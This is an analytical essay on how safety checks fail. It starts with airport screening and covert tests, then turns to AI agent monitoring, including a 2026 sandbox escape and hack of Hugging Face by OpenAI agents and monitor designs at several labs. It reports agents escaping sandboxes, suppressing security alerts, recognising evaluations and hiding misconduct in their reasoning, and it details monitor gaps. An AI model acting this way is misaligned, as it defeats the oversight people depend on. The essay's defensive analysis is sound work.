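### Why people miss rare targets

TIP also makes threats seem more common, which matters because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had untrained volunteers search artificial baggage images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports these figures and lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms. In some laboratory studies where at most 10 per cent of images contained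 a target, miss rates reached 40 per cent or more.

Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and TSA officers. The targets they look for at work are even rarer than those in most experiments. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only about three or four in 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease.

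When targets are rare, people find a smaller share of them, raise fewer false alarms, and decide more quickly that nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes this as a shift towards more conservative responses, meaning that people are less willing to report a target. Eye-tracking studies have also found that people search less thoroughly, looking at fewer of the objects in each image.

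Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the misses, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer. This is similar to TIP, but in the experiment it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting artificial cases did not improve sensitivity over the simpler measure of having two people read each image.

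A hit rate measured with TIP therefore describes screeners who expect to see threats. If an airport turns projection off, as some US airports did, its screeners may miss more real threats, and the airport loses its way of noticing the decline.

When danger is rare, the people who check a monitor's alarms may become less attentive, even though a monitor with a fixed threshold works as before. If the monitor raises 1,000 alarms for every real incident, only about 0.1 per cent of the alarms they check are real. People who review random samples may also become less attentive. In the earlier example, if reviewers overlook 30 per cent of the incidents in their sample, the chance that they find none of the ten rises from 60 to 70 per cent.

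### Covert tests with real objects

TIP tests whether a screener notices a threat in an image, but not whether the scanner would have shown it. Undercover testers carry fake bombs and real or imitation weapons through airport checkpoints to test the scanner and the searches too.

In June 2015 ABC News, citing officials briefed on the results, reported that screeners had failed 67 out of 70 such tests (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). In one test, an undercover tester set off a metal detector, and screeners searched him by hand without finding the fake explosive taped to his back. TIP could not have tested that search, because the object never went through the X-ray machine.

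The official results are classified, so the figure of 67 misses in 70 tests remains unconfirmed. If it is right and the tests were a random sample, the true miss rate was between about 88 and 99 per cent. Roth (2015), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress in *TSA* that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across every airport tested. He blamed the technology, the procedures and human error.

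Roth said the 2015 testers were auditors without special knowledge or training, which counts against the objection that the tests were unfairly hard. By contrast, in 2013 the head of TSA had called the agency's own undercover testers "super terrorists" because they knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. Roth also said the 2015 tests took place at eight airports, while ABC referred to dozens.

The miss rate of 96 per cent and the TIP hit rate of 88 per cent come from different airports and measure different things. Suppose that a scanner shows a hidden weapon clearly half the time, a screener notices 88 per cent of the weapons shown clearly, and the bag search finds 80 per cent of those. The checkpoint would then stop only 35 per cent of weapons, despite its good TIP scores. *Individual differences* sets the 95 per cent reported by ABC beside radiologists' miss rates, which mistakenly treats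 the 2015 result as a measure of how often screeners overlook rare targets, when equipment and procedures caused some of the failures.

Later covert tests by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) again found vulnerabilities in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, both at checkpoints (DHS OIG, 2017) and in checked baggage screening (DHS OIG, *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA’s Checked Baggage Screening*, 2022). The published summaries give no miss rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether screening improved.

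In July 2025 the department began letting passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. Covert tests in the latest known audit then showed that TSA's scanners could not screen shoes effectively, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). More projected images would not have exposed this weakness, because TIP is based on the assumption that the scanner can detect the threat.

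Finding a fault is of little use if the people who could correct it never hear of it. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department restricted a key finding of the audit to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. The inspector general issued the final report in November 2025 and was still waiting for TSA's formal response in March 2026. The department's former secretary had testified that all the recommendations were already in place, but the inspector general said his office had received no evidence of that. GAO's earlier audit, *Aviation Security* (2019), found a similar problem. TSA's inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities from covert tests to a new process for correcting them, and by September 2018 TSA had not formally resolved any of them through it.

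### When screeners know it is a test

Covert tests are informative only if they stay secret. In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to repeat, at 40 airports, the covert tests that local staff normally ran. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, and TSA concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had difficulty finding testers the screeners would not recognise. One small airport used new recruits, members of the National Guard and staff from other federal agencies.

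The gap had not closed by 2018. GAO compared local teams' tests with headquarters teams' tests of the same scenarios, using about 15,600 results from fiscal year 2017 and the first half of 2018. At checkpoints, the local teams recorded higher detection rates in every six-month period, and the difference always exceeded TSA's own limit for reliable results. For checked baggage, the difference was within that limit.

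GAO's auditors found some likely reasons when they watched local tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener told them that colleagues often recognised a test because the same bag was used every time. The test items also varied in difficulty, because about 80 local teams built their own, using some materials they bought themselves.

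TSA's inspection office, which runs separate tests, works harder to avoid such clues. Its testers have detailed cover stories about their travel, and they tell the airport's security director about the test only just before it starts. They test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, because word spreads quickly. The office also discards results from any screener who has faced the same test item before.

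Tests can leak even when testers take care to keep them secret. In April 2006 the inspector general's staff had just begun tests at 14 airports when TSA sent a warning to about 388 of its employees. DHS OIG's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) reproduces the message, which described one tester's appearance and explained how the testers altered the dates on boarding passes. A senior official recalled it within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people received it, including four at airports still to be tested. TSA denied that the message had compromised the tests and said that airport police had spread the information first. That may be true, but because nobody told the inspector general about the message, the testers lost the chance to change their methods for the remaining 11 airports.

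Before they begin, testers can check planted cases for obvious clues by mixing them with real ones and asking experienced staff to tell them apart. If the staff do much better than chance, the people or programs under test may be able to do the same.

### Software that recognises a test

Software can detect tests too. In September 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. In a laboratory test, a car's driven wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays almost still. Volkswagen's software used signs such as speed, steering position and air pressure to detect a test, and then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Repeating the laboratory test would never have revealed the problem,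 but researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy when they drove cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to detect tests. An AI model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, because test scenarios often share features, such as an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside researchers reported that advanced language models could sometimes recognise evaluations. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a scenario was probably a test. In some experiments, models behaved better when they showed signs of recognising a test, and misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the related internal activity.

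This evidence weakens any safety claim that rests on good behaviour in obviously artificial scenarios. It does not show how often recognising a test changes what models do in ordinary use. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and a model that does mention one may not behave differently as a result.

A test of an AI monitor can be spoiled if either the monitor or the AI agent it watches recognises the test. An agent given an opportunity to do something dangerous may behave well because it recognises the test, leaving the monitor nothing to detect. A monitor that is itself a language model may flag a planted record because the record looks contrived, as a screener might spot a badly projected gun. Testers can make both less likely by building planted cases from real records and changing as little as possible. They should also compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in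 ordinary use, as the researchers did with the cars.

### When a real event looks like a drill

Planting enough demands to measure a miss rate can lead responders to mistake real ones for tests. In the example of a million records, a monitor that caught every demand would raise alarms for 300 planted demands and ten real incidents. A responder who assumed that all 310 were tests would be right 97 per cent of the time but would ignore every real incident.

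Planting fewer demands makes responders less tempted to assume that a demand is a test, but it takes longer to produce a useful result. With 30 planted demands and no misses, responders who always assumed a test would be wrong one time in four, but the upper limit on the miss rate would rise to about 10 per cent. Operators can partly avoid this conflict by stopping most planted demands at the detector's alarm and letting a few continue to the responders.

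For those few, responders should learn that a case is a test only after they have committed to a decision. In TIP, for example, the screener has to flag the bag before the system reveals that the threat was fictional. Someone outside the response team should keep a list of the planted cases, so that any case not on it counts as real.

The 2006 warning shows how a guess can go wrong. It described people with forged identity cards who were trying to place explosive devices on aircraft, and identified them as government testers. TSA later said the officer who forwarded it had suspected impostors. The inspector general did not believe this, because there was no sign that anyone at TSA had alerted the police, the FBI or the agency's own intelligence staff. The people were testers, but attackers who passed for testers might have met the same response.

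## Monitors that watch AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task on its own, for example by running commands, editing files and searching the web. Developers run too many agents for people to follow, so they rely on monitors. This protection can fail because no monitor is running where the agent works, the monitor misclassifies what it reads, the alert goes to a channel that nobody checks, or the responder mistakes a real alert for a test.

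### Four links from action to response

A monitor prevents harm only if four things happen in turn:

1. The monitor covers the workload, which is the training run, test or job that the agent is working on.
2. The monitor flags the dangerous behaviour.
3. The alert reaches someone.
4. That person responds in time.

Suppose, for illustration, that these links work 95, 95, 99 and 90 per cent of the time, where each figure is the chance that a link works if the earlier ones have. The chance that the whole chain works is:

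0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.80

| Link | Chance of working | Lost at this link, per 1,000 dangerous actions | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload covered | 95% | 50 | 950 |
| Behaviour flagged | 95% | 48 | 902 |
| Alert reaches someone | 99% | 9 | 893 |
| Response in time | 90% | 89 | 804 |

About 20 per cent of dangerous actions therefore get no effective response, which is a PFD of 0.2, twice the upper limit of SIL 1. The SIL bands are only a point of comparison for a monitor, but they show that four figures can each be respectable and still combine to give a result well short of even the lowest band.

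Perfecting any single link, including the detector, would not bring this chain to SIL 1, which requires it to work at least 90 per cent of the time. If every response came in time, the chain would work 89 per cent of the time. Perfect coverage and a perfect detector together would also give 89 per cent, because about a tenth of the alerts would still get a late response.

The coverage figure has to be the share of dangerous actions that occur in monitored workloads, which may be much lower than the share of traffic that the monitors read. If the monitors read 95 per cent of the traffic but half of all dangerous actions occur in the other 5 per cent, the chain works only 42 per cent of the time.

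### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the tests ran in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents escaped the sandbox while looking for solutions to their test problems.

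Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an article on a Spanish-language technology news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its misalignment monitors were not running during tests of hacking ability in which staff had deliberately removed other protections. Such monitors look for a model that deceives people, acts without permission or manipulates a test. In August OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It had considered these the workloads with the highest risk and had not included the hacking tests among them.

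OpenAI's staff and ordinary security tools did notice signs of trouble:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
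| 5 July | After an internal software service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity again | Staff stopped the tests and, on 20 July, found evidence linking them to the attack on Hugging Face |

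On 27 June, an alert reached people who investigated it and correctly identified its source, so the failure was in how they responded. The test may have misled them, since a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. The response on 5 July was more substantial, but it dealt only with the weaknesses staff had found and left the agents free to look for others. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

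Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI admitted some early signs could have prompted an earlier response. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have helped, but only if staff had then kept similar tests off until they understood what the agents were doing.

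### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring considerably. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a system with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. According to Diario TI, the early layers use little computing power and the later ones more.

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal calculations. OpenAI tunes them to catch as many cases as possible, at the cost of more false alarms.
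- Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, its use of tools and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the watched agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment. One investigator looks for cases that need intervention, and another for behaviour worth studying.
- Layer 3 operates on sensitive workloads. It compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

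The layers reduce the number of records that people have to read. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents produce a million records a day and the probes flag 2 per cent of them, or 20,000, which is already more than people could read. OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5 per cent of the records that the probes do not flag, which adds 49,000. If layer 1 passes on 1 per cent of these 69,000 records and layer 2 passes on 2 per cent of what it receives, people get about 14 alerts a day.

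A dangerous action reaches a person only if all four layers pass it on. If each layer passes on 97 per cent of the dangerous cases it receives, only 89 per cent reach a person. The layers are like four valves in a row on one sprinkler pipe, where any closed valve stops the water.

Records that the probes miss can still reach layer 1 through the random sample. OpenAI includes the sample because it is still assessing whether the probes can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The sample adds little protection against a single dangerous record. If the probes catch 90 per cent of such records, the sample raises the share reaching layer 1 to 90.5 per cent. It is more useful against prolonged misbehaviour. If an agent produces 20 dangerous records and the probes miss them all, the sample has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, provided that OpenAI samples each record independently.

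Monitors also need to follow an agent over a long period, because steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result that nobody would approve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company learned this during limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows each session from start to finish and can pause it for the user to inspect. The company published this account on 20 July, the day it found evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

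### What the monitors cover and what they depend on

OpenAI says it now monitors models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, in every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where they use tools. It also monitors most workloads of the models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal use of its coding agent, Codex.

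Claims about monitoring coverage need checking against an independent list of jobs. OpenAI said in March that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal coding traffic was unmonitored, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. A later outside review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, summarised by Diario TI, found that about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. With coverage of 90 per cent instead of 95, the illustrative chain would work 76 per cent of the time. A developer can look for such gaps by comparing the jobs its computers ran with the jobs its monitors received. The US airports that stopped projecting threats onto X-ray images went unnoticed because nobody made such a comparison.

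The second link is harder for outsiders to judge, because OpenAI's October account gives no detection rates. It reports that monitors built on the model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the monitor's written instructions for Sol. A developer who changes either the model or the instructions therefore has to measure the miss rate again.

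Layer 1 also depends on agents writing down what they are doing. If a model gets less reward in training when its chain of thought reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. OpenAI observed this effect in earlier research. For this reason, when a training sample sets off the monitors, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in the training data. OpenAI also says its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. An unchanged monitor could therefore miss more with each new generation of agents, and tests on recordings of older agents would not reveal that decline.

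OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking the monitors' flags throughout reinforcement learning and using them to help decide whether to continue or change the training. Fewer flags may mean that the model is behaving better or that the monitors are catching less of its misbehaviour. Planted test cases can help distinguish these explanations, although a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

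### The replay and the September case

OpenAI has reported two results of its own for the expanded system. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the first.

OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face.

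The replay mainly tests the second link. The monitors were not running on these tests in July, so OpenAI had to switch them on for the replay. During the replay, no responder had to decide whether to stop a valuable evaluation. OpenAI had also studied the incident for months and knew what the monitors had to find. Even if the incident had been chosen at random from all possible incidents, one success would only rule out a miss rate above 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

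The replay's most useful result is the length of the delay. Thirty hours is ample time for someone to read an alert and stop a test. The monitors would not have needed to be especially fast, but someone would have had to act on the alert more decisively than staff did on 27 June.

OpenAI used a different kind of replay for its long-running model. It recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and let the model act again with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity. With a recording, testers know which dangerous actions the monitor should find. A rerun can also show how the agent reacts when a monitor pauses it. But the agent may not repeat the original misbehaviour, so if the monitor raises no alarm, there may have been nothing to catch.

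The second result comes from a real demand. During a training run in September, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still in progress. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

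This is better evidence than the replay because all four links worked on an event that nobody had staged. But it is only one success, and it came from the type of workload with the best arrangements for waking people up.

### When responders are paged

OpenAI's technical report of August describes a system that pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Diario TI's account of the October publication describes more limited paging. The highest-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, but only alerts from training the most advanced models can page a responder at any hour. Other workloads send alerts only in working hours, and alerts to people are switched off for internal Codex traffic because of false alarms.

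Limiting alerts to working hours has a large effect on the fourth link. Suppose that staff work from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, and read any waiting alerts as soon as they arrive. If an alert is equally likely at any hour of the week, the chance that it waits too long depends on how quickly the agent could do harm:

| Time between alert and harm | Share of alerts that nobody reads in time |
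|---|---|
| 1 hour | 73% |
| 10 hours | 46% |
| 30 hours | 20% |
| More than 64 hours | 0% |

The July incident happened during evaluations, not training, so under the October arrangements an alert from a similar test might wait until morning or until Monday. Even if there were 30 hours to respond, one in five alerts would be answered too late. The fourth link would then work at most 80 per cent of the time, and the illustrative chain at most 71 per cent.

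The false alarms are an obstacle, however. In the earlier example of 14 alerts a day, about 11 would arrive outside working hours, and few people would stay on such a rota for long. A developer can page people only for the most serious cases, accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms, or let software act when nobody answers. OpenAI is working on the last option, a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

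Customers take on some of the responsibility when they use OpenAI's models. A version of the system monitors outside use of models that exceed OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber capability, when those models use tools. It can pause a conversation, but it does not routinely refer cases to OpenAI's own reviewers. Business customers can arrange to receive its alerts, in which case they also need a rota of staff to respond. The system's coverage is also less complete, because it does not monitor every way of connecting to the models, and OpenAI's promises not to retain some customers' data can limit the information available to it.

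### Monitoring at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's main competitors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have published accounts of their own monitoring. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), all three companies describe systems with several layers and rely on reading the models' reasoning, although they consider it fragile evidence. A change in how models reason could therefore weaken monitoring at all three at once.

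Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its approach to monitoring in an August 2026 risk report, using data up to 15 July. Its automated system reviews transcripts of internal use afterwards. The monitors are weaker models than the agents they watch, which may make them cheaper to run and easier to trust, but they may also fail to understand what a stronger model is doing. A separate monitor searches training data for cases where a model got its reward by cheating, and Anthropic says it does not train its models against that monitor.

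Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use takes place where its monitors operate, but it gives no percentages. It reviews only a 0.2 per cent sample of some traffic. That traffic included the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models accessed real systems without authorisation. If an incident produces 100 dangerous records, a random 0.2 per cent sample has an 18 per cent chance of including at least one of them, compared with 99 per cent for a 5 per cent sample. Anthropic and OpenAI both did little or no monitoring of tests that asked models to attack computer systems.

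Review after the event also limits the fourth link. It can reveal a pattern of misconduct that developed over weeks, but it cannot stop an agent that needs only an hour to cause harm. OpenAI's monitors run alongside the agents without delaying each action, so they too depend on someone stopping the agent before it goes further.

METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in October and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards. If that is right, the same monitoring will give less protection as the models improve.

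### Silent breaks in the alert path

A flagged case reaches a person only if the alerting software, the on-call rota and somebody's phone all work. An alert may reach nobody because a password has expired, someone has renamed a chat channel, or the rota still lists an employee who has left. Agents can also interfere with alerts. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system, in one case by suppressing automatic security alerts (NDTV's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Parts Of An Internal Monitoring System*).

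After the path breaks, the monitor may keep flagging cases while staff see an empty channel. The λτ/2 formula applies to this hidden failure. The table below assumes that the path breaks once a year on average and that each test finds any break. In the last column, the other three links keep their earlier values.

| Test interval | Share of time the alert path is down | Chance that the whole chain works |
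|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.14% | 81% |
| 1 week | 1% | 80% |
| 1 month | 4% | 78% |
| 3 months | About 12% | 71% |

The 99 per cent assumed for the third link therefore corresponds to weekly testing. Testing weekly instead of quarterly improves the chain by 9 percentage points, probably with much less effort than a comparable improvement in the detector would take. Daily tests add only about one point more, because the other links then cause almost all the failures.

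The test has to cover the whole path from the monitor to the person who responds. An automatic message that stops at the paging service will not reveal that the responder has muted the phone. Suppose that the path breaks once a year on average, that a daily automatic test finds 80 per cent of breaks, and that a monthly test, in which a person has to reply, finds the rest. The path is then down 0.94 per cent of the time, and nearly nine tenths of that downtime comes from breaks that only the monthly test can find. Running the automatic test hourly would therefore reduce the downtime only slightly. A separate system should raise the alarm if the reply does not come, because a broken path cannot carry a warning of its own failure.

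Sending each alert by two routes also helps. If the routes are tested weekly and 10 per cent of breaks affect both, both would be down about 0.11 per cent of the time. This works only if the routes use different software and different people.

These figures assume that breaks occur at a steady rate. If agents can edit the code or settings that send alerts, the rate may rise with the number of agents at work, and a break may become more likely when an agent is doing something that people would want to know about. Preventing agents from changing the alert path is a better remedy than a random test schedule, which does not solve the timing problem.

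### A safety case for each workload

A company-wide average coverage figure can hide the most serious gaps, because the monitor is usually either running on a given workload or not. Average coverage of 95 per cent may mean that 19 workloads out of 20 have a monitoring chain that works 85 per cent of the time and the twentieth has no protection.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began deciding for each workload whether the affected models could run again, subject to conditions on networks, monitoring and review. A monitoring safety case for each workload would extend that approach by setting out the evidence that each link works for that workload and the events that would make the evidence out of date.

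| Link | Evidence | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Workload covered | The job appears in the monitor's records as well as in the list of jobs that ran | After a change in tools or in how staff start the job |
| Behaviour flagged | Miss rate on planted and recorded cases of the kinds this workload could produce | After a change to the agent, the monitor's model, its instructions or its threshold |
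| Alert reaches someone | A recent test message that a person answered | On a fixed schedule, and after changes to the rota or the software |
| Response in time | Timed exercises, including some at night and at weekends | After staff changes, or when a new agent could do harm faster |

If OpenAI had required such a case for its hacking tests in June, the first row would have shown that no misalignment monitor was running. Someone would then have had to switch one on, justify running the tests without one, or postpone them.

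The developer that runs a workload also has an interest in approving it, so outsiders should check the evidence. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about monitoring. The first three claims are that monitors operate wherever the company uses agents internally, that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the company can trust the monitors. The first two claims closely match the first two links of the chain.

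Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so an agent and its monitor may have similar training and make the same mistake about what an instruction permits. This is a common cause failure. If 10 per cent of dangerous actions result from mistakes that the monitor shares, and it passes them all, its miss rate will be at least 10 per cent however well it handles the rest. Evaluators can look for shared mistakes by giving the same cases to a monitor built on a different company's model and comparing the results.

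Making a separate case for each workload also lets the developer match the requirement to the danger. Suppose a developer will tolerate one unanswered dangerous action every ten years. A workload that produces one dangerous action a year then needs a chain with a failure probability of at most 0.1, while one that produces 20 a year needs at most 0.005. The illustrative chain, at 0.2, would fail both requirements. For the second workload, it would leave about four dangerous actions a year without an effective response, so the developer would need to reduce the agents' access as well as improve the monitoring.

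## Testing the response after the alarm

An alarm protects people only if something acts on it in time and leaves the system in a safe state. Testers therefore need to check whether the response happens, how long it takes, and what state the system ends up in. A truck that brakes for the shadow of a bridge, for example, responds immediately but ends up stopped in moving traffic.

### The time budget

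A danger takes time to grow from its first detectable sign into harm. Within that time, the safeguard has to detect it, a person or a program has to decide what to do, and the action has to take effect:

Detection time + decision time + action time < time from first sign to harm

Suppose a tank has room for 100 cubic metres above its high-level alarm, and petrol flows in at 550 cubic metres an hour, about the rate at Buncefield. The tank will overflow in about 11 minutes. If the alarm sounds within one minute, an operator takes five minutes to confirm the danger and the valves take two minutes to close, the response takes up to eight minutes, which leaves about three to spare. If the site later doubles the filling rate, the tank will overflow in about 5.5 minutes, before the valves have closed, even if the alarm, the operator and the valves all perform as well as they did in the test. Any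 change that makes the danger develop faster is therefore a reason to test the response again.

Average response times can be misleading. If the operator usually takes five minutes but takes more than eight on one occasion in ten, the tank will overflow on one demand in ten even at the original rate, giving a PFD of 0.1 from slow responses alone.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US share prices fell 22.6 per cent. US exchanges then introduced market-wide circuit breakers, which stop all share trading when prices fall too far. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) explains how they work. Every second, a computer compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its value at the previous day's close. If the index has fallen 7 per cent, the computer sends a message to the exchanges, which halt trading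 in every share for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent causes another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

The exchanges had trouble choosing these thresholds. The breakers first halted trading on 27 October 1997, after a fall of only 4.54 per cent. Prices kept falling when trading resumed, and a second trigger closed the market for the day. Observers generally thought afterwards that the thresholds had been too low, and so close together that they may have added to the selling. In 1998 the exchanges raised them to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. In May 2010 the market fell about 9 per cent in 13 minutes without triggering a halt, and the exchanges then lowered the thresholds to their present levels.

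The breakers did not act again until 9 March 2020, more than 22 years after the first activation. By then the operators of the shared market data feeds were running four industry tests a year. Each exchange had to join at least two, but most trading firms could choose whether to take part.

While preparing for a 2019 test, the exchanges discovered that they planned to open in different ways on the day after a 20 per cent fall had halted trading. No earlier test had covered that opening. They agreed in March 2020 to open as on any other day, and tested this successfully in September. They then decided that they did not need to repeat the test in 2021. This was reasonable, because the exchanges use the normal opening procedure every day and would notice if it failed.

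### Whether the halts calmed trading

The 7 per cent breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as fear of the pandemic spread. Times are local to New York, and falls are measured from the previous day's close.

| Date | Time of halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 12.2% | 12.0% |
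| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities promptly each time. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures on the same index, did not receive the automatic messages. Its staff stopped trading by hand about a minute after each trigger, when they heard the announcement on a conference call. Traders bought and sold about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. The delay would probably have been longer if officials had not seen prices falling and opened the call before the index reached 7 per cent.

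The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Prices became less volatile soon after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of each halt ending. But the group consisted of exchanges, the brokerage industry's regulator and advisers from trading and investment firms, so it was assessing a system that its members run and use. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the market opening, when trading is often unsettled, so volatility might have declined anyway.

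*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison group. It found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed. However, the halts increased trading volume and particularly supported purchases of the worst-hit shares, so the study concludes that they helped to stabilise the market. Investment Executive reported that the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, also judged the breakers effective and that its research also found wider price gaps after the halts.

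Critics of circuit breakers fear a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so trigger it. An advisory committee raised this concern in 2016, citing evidence from China. The federation's research found the opposite in March 2020, with traders holding back just before the halts, according to Global Trading. The index also fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March without reaching 7 per cent. These events don't show what would happen near the 20 per cent threshold, where traders would risk being unable to sell until the next day.

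There is strong evidence that the halts worked mechanically and moderate evidence that they calmed trading. All four happened within ten days during the same crisis, so they provide less evidence than four independent trials would.

### Kill functions at trading firms

A circuit breaker stops the whole market, but a single firm's faulty program can do damage long before prices fall 7 per cent. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) therefore requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. The firm must also know which algorithm and trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one of them without stopping the rest.

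*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator ESMA, explains that a firm can use a combination of switches and procedures, provided that one decision is enough to withdraw all the orders at once. The firm does not need a single button connected to every system.

The rule covers most of the time budget. Monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms must periodically test their emergency contact procedures, including those for nights and weekends, to ensure that staff with enough authority can reach one another in time. They must also limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat automatically. When a strategy reaches the limit, the system must disable itself until a designated staff member turns it back on.

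Once a year, firms must check that their controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The test must not affect live trading. This makes it safer, but it may miss a fault in the connection between the kill function and the live system. A small live test, such as placing a few harmless orders and cancelling them with the real kill function, would help to find such a fault.

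Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. A firm that has bought shares in one market and was about to sell them in another still owns the shares, and may lose money if their price falls. The regulation therefore requires a plan for managing outstanding orders and positions, and a way to shut down without disrupting the market. Firms must test these arrangements every year.

Firms subject to such a rule may still test poorly. FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) assessed how a sample of firms in the UK complied with the regulation, which still applies there. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, the weaknesses it found included inconsistent testing records and unclear responsibility for controls.

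### An aircraft that lands itself

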